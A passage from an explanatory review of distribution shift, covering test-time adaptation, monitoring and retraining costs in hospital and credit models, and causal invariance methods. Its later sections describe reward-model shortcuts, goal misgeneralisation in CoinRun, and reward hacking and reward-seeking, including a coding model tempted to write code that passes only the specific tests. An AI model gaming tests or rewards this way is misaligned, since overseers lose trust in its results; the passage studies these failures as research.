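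Adaptation also takes time. *Tempora* (Sreeram, Kwon and Mascolo, 2026) tested nine methods on severely corrupted photographs under time limits. When images arrived as fast as the unadapted model could process them, Tent missed 59% of the batches because it was still updating. With missed images counted as errors, its accuracy was 16.6%, compared with 18.2% for no adaptation and 30.8% for recalculation alone. The method that was most accurate on most corruptions without a time limit came first in only 29 of 240 timed comparisons.

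In another test, Sreeram and colleagues allowed one second of extra computation and then froze the model. Five of the six methods that update the network's weights fell to 0.1% accuracy, no better than guessing among 1,000 classes, because they had replaced the training statistics with estimates from too few images. The sixth kept the training statistics and stayed at 32%.

All these experiments changed how photographs looked but not their correct labels. At hospital B, the inputs look normal but a fever has become weaker evidence of sepsis, so Tent could only make the model more confident in its false alerts.

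### The cost of delay

A damaged model keeps making extra errors until someone repairs or suspends it. In Zhang and colleagues' language-model test, harder questions began arriving at step 200, and the alarm came around step 500. At 16 questions per step, the model answered about 4,800 questions in between.

The size of the rise in error affects how long detection takes. The table assumes that the usual error is 10% and that the hospital knows this exactly. It also assumes a single test with a 5% chance of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting the rise. Continuous monitoring would need more cases.

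| Rise in error | Labelled cases needed | Extra errors if every case has a label | Extra errors if one case in 16 has a label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 points | 1,470 | 29 | 470 |
| 5 points | 250 | 13 | 200 |
| 10 points | 70 | 7 | 110 |
| 20 points | 20 | 4 | 64 |

A small rise in the error rate causes more extra errors before it is detected than a large one, because halving the rise halves the extra errors per patient but roughly quadruples the number of patients needed to detect it. A tolerance set high enough to avoid false alarms would let the smallest rises continue indefinitely.

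When outcomes arrive late, a model makes more errors before the shift can be detected and repaired. Suppose a model predicts death within 14 days for 100 patients a day, and its error rate rises by 10 percentage points. The hospital treats the 70 patients it needs for the test on the first day, but doesn't know all their outcomes until day 15, after about 150 extra errors. If retraining requires 2,000 new cases, the last of their outcomes arrives on day 34, after about 340 extra errors.

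A label-free alarm on the first day wouldn't let the hospital retrain the model any sooner, because it would still have to wait for the outcomes. The alarm would let the hospital suspend the model for those 34 days, which helps only if the doctors make fewer mistakes without the model.

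## Prevention and correction tested on the same task

Most studies compare prevention with ordinary training, or one monitor with another, but a hospital has to choose among approaches with different requirements before and after deployment.

| Approach | Needs before deployment | Needs in use | Shifts it covers | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Causal diagram | A correct diagram showing which mechanisms may change | Nothing | Any change in those mechanisms | The diagram lacks an arrow, or the shift never comes |
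| Invariance across environments | Several sources that differ in the right ways | Nothing | Changes like those between the sources | A link holds in every source, then breaks |
| Limited robustness (anchor regression, group DRO) | Anchors or groups for the training data | Nothing | Shifts up to a chosen size, or new mixtures of known groups | The shift is larger or of a new kind |
| Ordinary training | Many varied records | Nothing | Changes that leave the learned rule accurate | A link the model relies on breaks |
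| Correction without labels | A trained model, sometimes its training data | Unlabelled target cases | A new mix of inputs or outcomes, or a new appearance | The relation between inputs and outcome changes |
| Monitoring and retraining | A trained model | Prompt, representative labels | Any shift that lasts long enough | Errors pile up before the repair |

Only a few studies have tried methods from several rows on the same data.

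### Twelve years of intensive care

*Evaluation of domain generalization and adaptation on improving model robustness* (Guo, Pfohl and colleagues, 2022) used records of 53,150 intensive care patients at a Boston hospital, divided into four periods: 2008–2010, 2011–2013, 2014–2016 and 2017–2019. Four hours after admission, neural networks predicted the risk of death within a week, a stay of more than three further days, invasive ventilation within a day, and sepsis within a week.

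Networks trained only on the first period did worse on later patients. The decline was largest for sepsis, where AUROC fell by 0.090 in the last period.

Guo and colleagues then tried several remedies, with ordinary training on 2008–2016 as the baseline:

- For prevention, they treated the three earlier periods as environments. They tested IRM, group DRO and three methods that make a network's learned features or predictions look alike in every period.
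- For correction without labels, they used the same three matching methods to align the earlier patients with 100 to 1,500 unlabelled patients from 2017–2019.
- For retraining, they trained new networks on labelled patients from 2017–2019.

Prevention and label-free correction performed about as well as the baseline, with some versions slightly better and others slightly worse. Retraining raised AUROC by up to 0.071, though it did not help in every comparison for death and ventilation. The retrained networks learned from fewer than half as many patients as the baseline networks.

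The table shows what this means for 100 patients from 2017–2019, 11 of whom develop sepsis. The hospital treats a predicted risk above 10% as a warning.

| Training data | False alarms | Missed sepsis cases |
|---|---|---|
| 2008–2010 | 32 | 5 |
| 2008–2016 | 29 | 3 |
| 2008–2016, plus 1,500 unlabelled recent patients | 28 | 3 |
| 2017–2019 | 23 | 4 |

On data from its own period, the first model would have given 25 false alarms and missed 4 cases. Training on data up to 2016 reduced the missed cases to 3, but removed only 3 of the 7 extra false alarms. Using the unlabelled patients made almost no difference. The retrained model gave the fewest false alarms but missed one more case than the two models above it. At this cutoff, the choice therefore depends on how much worse a missed case is than a false alarm.

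The comparison favors retraining, because the new networks had labels from the same years as the test patients. A hospital would have those labels only after treating many of those patients. The comparison may also put prevention at a disadvantage, because three periods at one hospital are few environments, and the associations that stopped holding after 2016 may not have varied before then. Tuning on held-out patients from 2014–2016 tended to select weak invariance penalties, as tuning did on Colored MNIST, but here stronger penalties didn't help either.

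Guo and colleagues did not test a method based on a causal diagram, but they suggest using knowledge of which mechanisms are likely to stay stable, and cite graph surgery as an example. *EHR foundation models improve robustness in the presence of temporal distribution shift* (2023) supports another option, broader pretraining.

### When local records make outside data unnecessary

In their study of nine intensive care databases, Londschien and colleagues asked how the best approach changes as a hospital collects its own labelled records. They drew random samples of 25, 35, 50 and more patients from the target hospital and repeated this 20 times. They compared three options: using a model trained elsewhere without changing it, refitting that model on the local patients, and training a new model on the local patients alone.

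For linear models, refitting means finding the weights b that minimise

Σ (y − xb)² + α · ‖b − b_source‖²,

where the sum runs over the local patients and b_source contains the weights learned elsewhere. With a single input of variance 1, the result is a weighted average of the outside weight and the one that the n local patients would give alone, and the local share is about n/(n + α). If α is 100, 25 patients get a share of 20% and 400 patients get 80%. For decision trees, Londschien and colleagues keep the questions that each tree asks and adjust only the numbers at the ends of its branches, because this takes fewer patients than learning new questions.

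As the number of local patients grew, the best option changed from using the outside model unchanged to refitting it. For five of the six main databases, the outside data added nothing once the hospital had about 10,000 to 50,000 patients of its own.

Prevention and correction were therefore useful at different stages. Anchor regression can improve the model that a hospital starts with, and refitting becomes more useful as outcomes arrive. The study doesn't show how much of anchor regression's benefit remains after refitting, because it set the strength of anchor regression by cross-validation on the local patients, with ordinary training as one of the options.

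### Using a few labels to choose stable features

A developer with partial causal knowledge may have several sets of features that could be stable but not know which will work in the target domain. A few labelled target cases can help the developer choose. In *How Useful is Causal Invariance for Domain Adaptation in Finite-Sample Settings?*, Kostin, Jalaldoust and colleagues (2026) work out how many labels this takes in linear regression with plentiful source data.

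The example is a simplified model of skin cancer with two causes, X1 and X2, and two symptoms, X3 and X4. All noise terms have variance 1.

- Y = X1 + X2 + noise
- X3 = Y + noise
- X4 = Y + noise

The target population has a different skin tone, which adds a fixed amount t to X3. The averages of X1 and X2 also rise by t, but this doesn't harm a model that uses both. X4 depends on the disease as before, though the developer may not know this.

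A model that uses only the two causes has a mean squared error of 1 in both populations. Adding the stable symptom X4 lowers it to 1/2. A model with all four features has an error of 1/3 in the source, but it gives X3 a weight of 1/3, so the shift moves its predictions by t/3 and raises its error to 1/3 + t²/9.

A developer who knows the diagram and which mechanisms may shift, but not the size of t, has to choose between using all the features and leaving out X3. The last column gives 1 divided by the gap in error. The number of labels needed to choose reliably is roughly proportional to this figure.

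| Shift t | Error with all features | Error without X3 | Gap | 1 / gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.17 | 6 |
| 1 | 0.44 | 0.50 | 0.06 | 18 |
| 1.22 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 | – |
| 2 | 0.78 | 0.50 | 0.28 | 3.6 |
| 3 | 1.33 | 0.50 | 0.83 | 1.2 |

When the shift is large, the bad model is so inaccurate that very few labels are needed to identify it. Near t = 1.22, the two models perform almost equally well, and even a large sample may not show which is better.

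The number of labels needed to compare two models can grow more slowly than 1/gap², the rate for estimating a single error rate. This is because two models with similar errors often make similar predictions, which makes the difference between their losses less noisy. If one model is close to the best possible, the total difference over n cases is about n · gap, while its random variation is proportional to √(n · gap). The difference clearly exceeds the random variation once n is a few times 1/gap.

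Kostin and colleagues use the following procedure:

1. Train one model on the source data for each candidate set of features, and split the labelled target cases into two halves.
2. Train a model from scratch on the first half. Discard any candidate whose predictions differ from this model's by more than the uncertainty in such a small sample can explain. If no candidate is left, use the new model.
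3. On the second half, combine the remaining candidates into a weighted average that favours those with lower error. Discard candidates whose predictions are too far from the average, and repeat until the list stops changing. If a round would discard every candidate, use the one closest to the average.

The second step protects against negative transfer, in which source data make the result worse than training on the target alone. The third finds the best of the remaining candidates, or does about as well, if the gap is at least of order

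log(number of candidates) / (number of target labels).

The theorem also requires low error from the best candidate, enough source data, a limited change in the inputs and a minimum number of target labels that grows with the number of features.

Causal knowledge helps by reducing the number of candidate feature sets. Without it, 25 features give about 33 million candidate sets, a number whose natural logarithm is 17.3. If the developer can narrow these to eight sets, the logarithm falls to 2.1, and the same gap requires about an eighth as many labels. The reduction may be smaller in practice because the second step removes many poor candidates anyway.

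A matching impossibility result covers the case of two candidates. If the number of labels is below a constant divided by the gap, then for any learning method, even one with unlimited source data, there are problems where its error exceeds the best possible by at least an eighth of the gap, with a probability that doesn't shrink to zero. It is still unknown whether the logarithm is necessary for longer lists. The practical loss from a gap too small to detect is limited, because choosing the worse of two candidates increases the error only by the gap.

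### Invariance tests and the skin-cancer example

The same example shows how a few labels can correct an invariance method's bad choice. Suppose two source populations differ only in the average of X1. Every set of features that includes X1 then has a stable relation to the outcome across the sources, which gives eight candidate sets. Invariant causal prediction returns X1, the only feature that all eight share. X1 is a cause, but a model that uses it alone does not account for the change in X2, and its target error is 2 + t². IRM, V-REx and group DRO all give the same model as ordinary training, whose error also grows without limit.

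Keeping all eight candidates and choosing among them with target labels works much better. Two candidates, the two causes alone and the two causes with X4, have stable errors, while the errors of the other six grow with t². In simulations with four labels, Kostin and colleagues' procedure still did poorly on moderate shifts, especially when the candidate list was longer. It did much better with eight labels. For large shifts, it found the best stable model even when the list contained every possible set, so causal knowledge mattered most when the shift was moderate and labels were very scarce.

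Kostin and colleagues also ran three tests on real data. The first used a light tunnel, a laboratory device with a known causal structure that contains lamps, polarising filters and sensors. The three source environments had 10,000 measurements each, and the target was a new intervention that caused a strong shift. The ordinary source model had the highest error, followed by anchor regression and then invariant causal prediction. Kostin and colleagues' procedure had a low error with few target labels. With more target labels, it beat picking the candidate with the lowest measured error.

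The second task was to predict the activity of one gene from nine others after an experiment had suppressed one of the genes. Invariance testing rejected every set of features, probably because many unrecorded genes affected the results. The researchers then gave their procedure all 512 possible sets, so this experiment tests the procedure but not the value of causal knowledge.

The third test used photographs from the light tunnel and a fixed image network. Ordinary training, IRM and group DRO produced almost the same model from the three source environments, and its target error was high. Using target labels to choose among 21 such models worked better. As labels accumulated, only Kostin and colleagues' procedure switched successfully from the best source model to a locally trained one. In these experiments, Kostin and colleagues set the cutoffs for discarding candidates by a rule of thumb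 that the theorem doesn't cover.

### Making use of unstable features

A stable model can also help a developer use unstable features again after a shift. *Spuriosity Didn't Kill the Classifier* (2023) proposes using the stable model's predictions on unlabelled target cases as pseudo-labels. A second model learns from these how the unstable features relate to the outcome in the target. The method then corrects for mistakes in the pseudo-labels, and a final model combines the stable and unstable features.

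Colored MNIST shows why the correction matters. In its test environment, shape gives the right label 75% of the time and colour only 10%, but the developer doesn't know the figure for colour. Let a be the true rate of agreement between colour and label. Colour agrees with the shape-based pseudo-label when both are right or both are wrong, so the rate of agreement in the unlabelled images is

0.75a + 0.25(1 − a) = 0.25 + 0.5a.

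The developer observes a rate of 30% and can work out that a = 0.1. The best prediction is now the opposite of what the colour used to suggest, and it is right 90% of the time. Without the correction, the developer would think colour was right 30% of the time. The combined model would then follow shape whenever the two conflicted, and would be right only 75% of the time. With the correction, the combined model is 15 points more accurate than the best invariant model, and it uses no target labels.

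The calculation assumes that shape is still right 75% of the time and that, among digits with the same label, its mistakes are unrelated to colour. If shape were instead right 25% of the time and colour 90%, the unlabelled images would look the same, but the corrected model would be wrong 90% of the time. A developer who reuses unstable features this way has to be right about which features are stable.

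*Beyond Invariance: Test-Time Label-Shift Adaptation* (2022) takes a related approach for cases where the misleading cue is recorded in the training data. It extends the label-shift correction in the pneumonia example by treating each combination of label and cue as a separate class, then using unlabelled target data to correct for changes in how common the combinations are. The method assumes that examples of each combination look the same in the source and target data.

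### Worst-case training with unlabelled target data

Kim, Jo and colleagues (2026), in *Distributionally Robust Classification for Multi-Source Unsupervised Domain Adaptation*, combine worst-case training with a small number of unlabelled target cases. Their method has four steps:

1. Train a network on all the source data and keep its learned features.
2. Draw ten random samples from the source data and fit a simple classifier to each. The classifiers differ somewhat because the mix of cases differs between samples.
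3. Give each target case a pseudo-label that is a weighted average of the ten classifiers' predicted probabilities.
4. Train a final classifier on the target cases, while an opposing calculation changes the weights and slightly alters the features to make its loss as large as possible.

If z(x) stands for the features of case x, p_k for the kth classifier's probabilities and β_k for its weight, the final classifier f minimises

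max over β of the average of [ max over z′ of loss(f(z′), Σ β_k p_k(x)) ].

Here z′ must stay within a chosen distance of z(x), in case the target sample is too small to be representative. The weights β must stay within a chosen distance of equal weights, to reduce the risk of relying on the wrong source cases.

Kim and colleagues tested this on Waterbirds, CelebA and a version of Colored MNIST. Each dataset has four combinations of label and misleading cue. They used the three common ones as the source and the rarest as the target, which left only 56 unlabelled target pictures for Waterbirds and 1,387 for CelebA. The table shows percentage accuracies on the target.

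| Method | Waterbirds | CelebA | Colored MNIST |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 48.4 | 35.5 | 0.9 |
| Group DRO, source data only | 61.4 | 63.0 | 3.4 |
| Kim and colleagues, tuned on labelled target cases | 87.3 | 85.0 | 7.5 |
| Kim and colleagues, tuned without target labels | 83.3 | 76.0 | 4.9 |
| Group DRO with labelled target data | 90.6 | 89.3 | 73.1 |

Even when tuned without target labels, the method gained 35 points over ordinary training on Waterbirds and about 40 on CelebA. Nine standard adaptation methods did much worse, and on CelebA all nine fell below ordinary training, because matching the source and target can align the misleading cue instead of the useful features.

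These gains are hard to interpret because the target contains only one combination of label and cue, so every target picture has the same correct answer. A model that always gave that answer would score 100%. In Waterbirds, for example, a method could score better just by calling more birds water birds. A fairer test would include both kinds of bird against a land background. On Colored MNIST, where the misleading cue is strongest, the method barely helped, and only labelled target data brought accuracy above 8%.

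### What monitoring and retraining cost

The tests above leave out the cost of target data. A hospital has to collect outcomes, check the model and pay for each update, so a model that lasted longer without repair could save some of this money.

Rahman and Tabassum (2026), in *Modeling and Controlling Deployment Reliability under Temporal Distribution Shift*, compare ways of maintaining a credit-risk model, using 1.35 million loans from 2007 to 2018. They assign a cost of 5 to retraining the model and 1 to recalibrating it, which means adjusting its predicted probabilities without changing how it ranks borrowers. Retraining every year from 2010 to 2018 costs 45. Another policy does nothing after a small shift in the data, recalibrates after a moderate one if the probabilities have become inaccurate, and retrains after a severe one. This policy costs about 73% less than yearly retraining,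 with a modest loss in the model's ability to rank borrowers.

Their main measure of success is how little the model's performance changes from year to year. A model that is equally bad every year would get a perfect score, so this measure alone can't show that a policy is good. They also chose the policy's thresholds using data from the whole period, which a lender in 2010 would not have had. They assumed the costs, which cover updates but not monitoring or collecting outcomes.

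Regol, Schwinn and colleagues (2025), in *When to retrain a machine learning model*, add the cost of errors to the cost of retraining. Their objective is to minimise

α · (number of retrainings) + Σ (error rate in each period),

where α is the cost of one retraining divided by the cost of getting every prediction in a period wrong. They forecast how accurate the current model and a retrained one would be, using the records of a few earlier models, and retrain only if the expected benefit justifies the cost. On seven datasets, this beat policies that retrain whenever they detect a shift. Those policies retrain far too often when retraining is expensive.

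This objective puts prevention and retraining on one scale. Suppose an ordinary model's error rises by one percentage point each month after training, and one retraining counts as much as getting half of a month's predictions wrong, so α = 0.5. Retraining every m months adds 0.5/m + 0.01(m − 1)/2 to the average monthly cost. This addition is smallest at ten months, when it is 0.095. A stable model that never needed retraining would therefore be better if its error was less than 9.5 percentage points above that of a freshly trained ordinary model. Any extra spending on monitoring the ordinary model would raise that limit.

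No published study up to late 2026 seems to make this comparison with real costs. Rahman and Tabassum don't include a model trained for invariance among their policies, and Regol and colleagues mention robust training only as a way to reduce the need for retraining. *Unsupervised Characterization of Temporal Dataset Shifts as an Early Indicator* (2025) uses the same Boston records as Guo and colleagues to study how measures of shift relate to a mortality model's performance, but it covers only monitoring. The work on risk monitors that need only a few labels and the tabular benchmarks where causal features did poorly also leave out the cost of keeping a model in service.

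## Prevention and detection in language models and learning agents

A hospital's patients, scanners and payment rules change for reasons mostly unrelated to the model it uses. Language models are a harder case because their own training can cause distribution shift.

After a language model has learned from a large body of text, developers usually continue with reinforcement learning. The model produces answers, each answer receives a numerical reward, and training makes highly rewarded answers more likely. A model trained this way is a policy, a rule that gives the probability of each possible action in each situation. Some rewards come from automatic checks, such as whether a program passes its tests. Where no such check exists, developers use a reward model, a second model that learns to score answers from pairs in which people preferred one answer to the other. Its training minimises

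−log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

If one answer scores two points more than another, the reward model estimates that people would prefer it about 88% of the time.

### A shift that training causes

The source environment of a reward model is the set of answers that people compared. Its target environment is whatever the policy writes, which changes at every step of training. Developers usually penalise the policy for moving away from its starting point π₀, and the best policy is then

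π(a) ∝ π₀(a) · exp(t · r(a)),

where a larger t means a weaker penalty and so a stronger push towards high scores.

In an invented example, the starting policy's answers vary in quality Q and length L, which are independent and normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1. The reward model was trained on people's comparisons of answers by other writers, whose better answers tended to be longer, so it scores an answer as Q + L. Users like quality but dislike answers that are much longer or shorter than usual, and the true value of an answer is Q − L²/2. The formula above implies that training raises average quality and average length by t each.

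| t | Average length | Average score | Average true value | True value if the reward model ignored length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 2 | 4 | −0.5 | 1.5 |
| 3 | 3 | 6 | −2 | 2.5 |

The score keeps rising, but beyond t = 1 the true value falls, and by t = 3 users are worse off than before training.

This weakens the break-even argument for keeping every predictive feature. That argument assumes that a correlation breaks with some fixed probability, regardless of the reward model. Here, training pushes the policy toward answers that the reward model scores too highly, so the more weight the reward model gives to length, the sooner the link between length and value breaks.

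A developer can also correct the error by pausing training, asking people to compare the policy's current answers, and retraining the reward model on those comparisons. At t = 2, a linear reward model fitted to the true value of the current answers would give length a weight of −2, and further training would shorten the answers. But the developer has to collect new comparisons whenever the policy has changed enough, and people have to be able to judge the answers.

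### An agent that keeps its skills

A policy can also fail when its reward was correct throughout training. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Di Langosco and colleagues used CoinRun, a video game in which an agent starts on the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin, the only source of reward. During training the coin was always at the far right, next to a wall. When the researchers placed it at random, the agent still dodged the obstacles skilfully but ran past the coin to the end of the level. An agent trained in mazes with cheese in the top right corner likewise went to that corner when the cheese was elsewhere.

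Goal misgeneralisation occurs when an agent keeps its skills in a new environment but uses them to pursue a goal other than the one its designers rewarded. Unlike a classifier that mislabels a cow on a beach, the agent acts on its error, and because it acts competently, it may do more damage than an incompetent agent would.

Success rates can hide the problem. *CoinRun* (2023) repeated the experiment with 100,000 generated levels and 200 million time steps of training. With the coin at random positions, the trained agent got it in 59.13% of levels, but a baseline agent got it in 55.50%, because an agent that moves right through a level will often run into the coin. The trained agent's small lead could easily come from its skill at avoiding monsters and lava. It did not seek out the coin and kept moving to the right past it.

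More levels of the same kind would not have helped, since following either cue earned the full reward in all of them. Changing a few levels does help, and when Di Langosco and colleagues trained a series of agents, goal misgeneralisation became less likely as they placed the coin at random in a larger share of levels. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) found that an agent trained with coins anywhere in the rightmost 20% of the level coped with coins placed anywhere in the level.

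Randomising the coin works well here because the wrong cue was only as good as the right one in training. In Colored MNIST, colour predicted the label better than shape did, so a few exceptions would not have made shape the better cue. In CoinRun a few exceptions break a tie. If running right misses about 44% of randomly placed coins, as the baseline did, then placing 5% of coins at random makes it miss about 2% of all coins, and an agent that aims for the coin earns more. (Training still has to find that better policy, so the improvement can be gradual.)

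When several goals earn the same reward in training, something other than the reward must determine which one an agent learns. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents through more than 100 sequences of tasks and tested them in over 250 unfamiliar environments. Salient features drove how the agents generalised. This might help a developer guess which wrong goal an agent will adopt, but the developer still has to think of the right feature beforehand to randomise it.

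### Pairs that differ in one attribute

For a reward model, the equivalent of moving the coin is to change one attribute of an answer and leave the rest alone. A causal reward model learns from such counterfactual pairs as well as from ordinary comparisons. There are two useful kinds:

- In a neutral pair, the developer changes something that shouldn't matter, for example by padding an answer with words that add nothing. Both versions should get the same score.
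- In a content pair, the developer changes something that should matter, for example by inserting a factual error without altering the length or style. The damaged version should score lower.

Neutral pairs add a penalty to the training objective,

λ · average of (r(a) − r(a′))²,

where a′ is the altered version of answer a. Setting λ to zero gives the ordinary reward model.

A simplified case shows the effect of the penalty. Suppose the reward model estimates quality Q, which has variance 1, as a weighted sum of two inputs. These are a direct signal S = Q + noise and the length L = Q + noise, each with its own noise of variance 1. Padding an answer by one unit of length changes its score by the weight on L, so the penalty is λ times the square of that weight. Minimising squared error plus the penalty gives L a weight of 1/(3 + 2λ).

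| λ | Weight on S | Weight on L | Squared error on the source data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| 1 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.36 |
| 10 | 0.48 | 0.04 | 0.46 |
| Very large | 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 |

Without a penalty, the model relies equally on the two clues, length and quality, as in the earlier example. A penalty of 1 halves its reliance on length relative to quality and adds only 0.03 to the error. Removing length altogether raises the error on the source data by half. Prevention usually increases error in this way, but the increase is easier to justify when a policy is about to be trained hard to maximise the reward model's score.

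A cruder method, which needs no pairs, penalises any correlation between score and length across a batch of answers. But better answers may be longer because they cover more. In the simplified case, even the scores of a perfect reward model, which returns Q exactly, would have a correlation of 0.71 with length, and the penalty would make them less accurate. Neutral pairs avoid this problem because they hold the content fixed.

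Neutral pairs, like the image pairs that Bai and colleagues used, protect only against variation that somebody thought to include. Someone also has to write the altered answers, usually with another language model, and a rewrite meant to change only the length may drop a qualification or add a claim.

Reward models have a further problem of their own, because people may simply like longer or more confident answers, whatever the content. Length then causes their choice. If raters everywhere share the preference, it is also invariant, and invariance methods such as IRM would keep it. A neutral pair overrides the raters by labelling two versions of an answer as equal. This may well be right, but preference data cannot settle it, because it is a decision about what the reward should measure.

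### A reward model that ignores the picture

Length is the most visible shortcut, but not the only one. In *The Devil Is in the Details*, Li, Wen and colleagues (2025) studied multimodal reward models, which score answers to questions about pictures. They built each one from InternVL2-8B, an eight-billion-parameter model, and trained it on one of three sets of comparisons (VLFeedback, POVID or RLHF-V). They tested each model on held-out comparisons from all three sets, giving three tests on familiar data and six on shifted data.

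Average accuracy was 91.4% on the familiar tests and 68.1% on the shifted ones. The model trained on POVID was right every time on held-out POVID data, but in one shifted test it scored 47.8%, slightly worse than guessing. Experiments with different amounts of training data suggested that the amount was not the deciding factor.

To find the cause, Li and colleagues took the pictures away. The table gives percentage accuracies on familiar data.

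| Pictures in training | Pictures in testing | VLFeedback | POVID | RLHF-V |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 87.1 | 100.0 | 87.0 |
| Yes | No | 82.5 | 98.8 | 84.3 |
| No | No | 85.4 | 99.5 | 85.5 |

A model that never sees the picture can hardly judge whether an answer describes it correctly, but it can still pick the preferred answer from the wording because of how the datasets were built. POVID produced its rejected answers by inserting false details into good ones, which often added descriptions unrelated to the question. A model can learn to penalize such descriptions without checking whether they are true.

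When Li and colleagues balanced the test sets so that length did not predict the preferred answer, the text-only models became only slightly less accurate. In the original data, the preferred answer was the longer one in 31.5% of POVID's comparisons, 59.8% of VLFeedback's and 67.8% of RLHF-V's. Comparing sources would expose this cue, since choosing the longer answer is usually right in RLHF-V and usually wrong in POVID. The subtler shortcuts in the wording are harder to name, and Li and colleagues doubt that anyone could remove them all by annotating the data more carefully.

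To measure how much the shortcuts mattered under shift, they used a text-only model to divide each shifted test into comparisons it got right and comparisons it got wrong. The ordinary multimodal model was on average 39.5 percentage points less accurate on the comparisons the text-only model got wrong, and the gap ranged from 14.2 to 57.5 points across the six tests. Some of that gap may reflect comparisons that are hard for any model, but its size suggests the multimodal models were mostly following the text.

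Their remedy trains a text-only reward model alongside the multimodal one, as a proxy for the shortcuts. Training gives more weight to comparisons that the text-only model gets wrong, so the multimodal model learns more from cases that require the image. Average accuracy across the six shifted tests rose from 68.1% to 78.5%, which closes a little under half of the gap to the ordinary model's accuracy on familiar data.

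The method resembles group DRO, except that nobody has to label the groups or name the misleading words. The developer only has to suspect that text alone shouldn't be enough to decide a comparison. The method also requires comparisons on which the shortcut fails. In POVID, the text-only model was right on 99.5% of held-out comparisons, so perhaps one in 200 can help correct the shortcut.

### Misleading cues in general models

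Models that answer questions about pictures show the same gap between ability and performance. Yang and colleagues tested each model on SpuriVerse, a test of misleading visual cues, and on ordinary questions from the same sources. The table gives the percentage accuracies of some of the newer models they tested. Guessing would score 40.7%.

| Model | Real pictures with a misleading cue | Artificial pictures with the same cues | Ordinary questions |
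|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 29.0 | 50.0 | 85.5 |
| o4-mini | 33.1 | 51.5 | 82.0 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 27.4 | 37.4 | 78.8 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 20.2 | 34.6 | 80.6 |

These models date from the first half of 2025 or earlier, and the strongest models at the end of 2026 are several generations newer. The scores show the weakness in those older models but are a poor guide to how current models would do.

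The results of an experiment with prompts may have held up better over time. Yang and colleagues told models that a picture might contain misleading features and asked them to describe those features before answering. On the real pictures, GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 16% to 42%, which is still barely better than guessing, while its accuracy on ordinary questions fell by only two points. A general request to reason step by step raised accuracy on the real pictures only to 25%. GPT-4o could evidently extract more from the pictures than it used in its first answers.

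### What adapting to every shift requires

Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, prove a version of the claim that an agent that copes with enough different shifts has learned what causes what. They use a causal graph with some environment variables, one decision and a utility, the quantity the agent should maximise. A shift is an intervention that sets an environment variable to a fixed value or to a function of the value it would otherwise have had, or a random mixture of such interventions. The agent has a policy for each shift, and its regret is how far that policy's expected utility falls below the highest achievable.

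If the regret is zero under every such shift, one can use the agent's policies alone to work out the causal graph and the probabilities of all the variables that influence the utility. If the regret is small but not zero, one can recover an approximate model, with an error that grows roughly in proportion to the regret.

An invented example shows how behaviour can reveal a causal model. A program decides whether to give an antibiotic, before seeing the patient. Treatment gains 1 if the infection is bacterial and loses 1 if it isn't. An observer describes a mixture of two environments. With probability q, nobody has a bacterial infection. Otherwise, something has given every patient a fever, and a share p of them have a bacterial infection. The expected gain from treatment is

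(1 − q)(2p − 1) − q.

The best program treats when this is positive. If it stops treating once q passes 0.375, the observer can solve for p and get 0.8. The observer then repeats the test in an environment where nobody has a fever. If p is again 0.8, fever doesn't cause bacterial infection, even though the two are correlated in ordinary records. A program that reversed the causal direction would switch at the wrong value of q and lose utility.

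The theorem rests on strong assumptions:

- The decision must not influence the environment variables that affect the utility. This rules out most games and most robots. *A Unifying Perspective on Causal World Models* (2026) cites a later paper that extends the result to agents whose actions do have such effects.
- No single decision may be best in every environment, because an agent could then succeed without knowing anything.
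- The agent must do well under the whole family of interventions and mixtures, which is far larger than any set of hospitals or countries.
- The result covers almost all environments. The exceptions are those where probabilities happen to cancel exactly.

The third assumption explains how the theorem can be true even though Nastl and Hardt found that models using every available feature did better than models restricted to causal ones. The natural shifts in their 16 tabular tasks were far less varied than the theorem requires, and a model could handle them using ordinary correlations. The theorem also gives no reason to prefer prevention to correction, because an agent may have acquired its causal model either before deployment or by adjusting to each new environment.

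The theorem also doesn't imply anything about whether an agent's goals are good, because the utility is given and the proof works for any utility that meets the assumptions. An agent that was extremely adaptable at reaching the right-hand wall would need to understand walls, enemies and obstacles, but it would not need to represent the coin unless the coin affected its progress. Similarly, an agent could understand perfectly well what its users want without acting on it.

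Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) similarly argue in *General agents contain world models* that an agent able to achieve a wide enough range of multi-step goals must contain a model that predicts the effects of its actions. *What Capable Agents Must Know* (2026) develops further theorems of this type for decisions under uncertainty. All of these results concern what a capable agent knows, not what it uses that knowledge for.

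### When varied training favours the wrong strategy

Randomising the coin suggests that developers should vary training as much as they can. But varied training rewards any strategy that works throughout training, including working out what the reward depends on and doing that.

*Alex Meinke's Shortform* (Meinke, 2026) distinguishes reward hacking from reward-seeking, which people often confuse. In reward hacking, a model gets a high reward for actions its designers didn't intend. In reward-seeking, it reasons about what would get a high reward and acts on the answer. Either can occur without the other. An early agent that steered a boat in circles to collect points was reward hacking, but it had no concept of reward to reason about. A coding model might notice that it could write its program to pass only the specific tests, but solve the problem properly because it judges that a grader would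 probably catch the shortcut. That model is reward-seeking, although nothing in its actions looks wrong.

Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), written with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, presents a mathematical framework for explaining why some traits become more common during reinforcement learning. Teun van der Weij and his co-authors call it trait selection decomposition. It quantifies the training pressures on a trait, so that researchers can test arguments that have so far been mostly verbal. One of its predictions is that, with a fixed amount of computation, more varied training favours strategies, such as seeking reward, that work across environments.

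A toy calculation, much simpler than theirs, shows why this might happen. Suppose a model can handle each of K training environments with either a habit specific to that environment or a general strategy. At the start, the general strategy is 1,000 times less likely than the habit. Training is split evenly across the environments and can add at most 10 units to the logarithm of a strategy's weight. The general strategy gets all 10 units, because practice in one environment carries over to the rest, while each habit gets 10/K.

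| Number of environments | Final share of the general strategy |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% |
| 2 | 13% |
| 5 | 75% |
| 20 | 93% |

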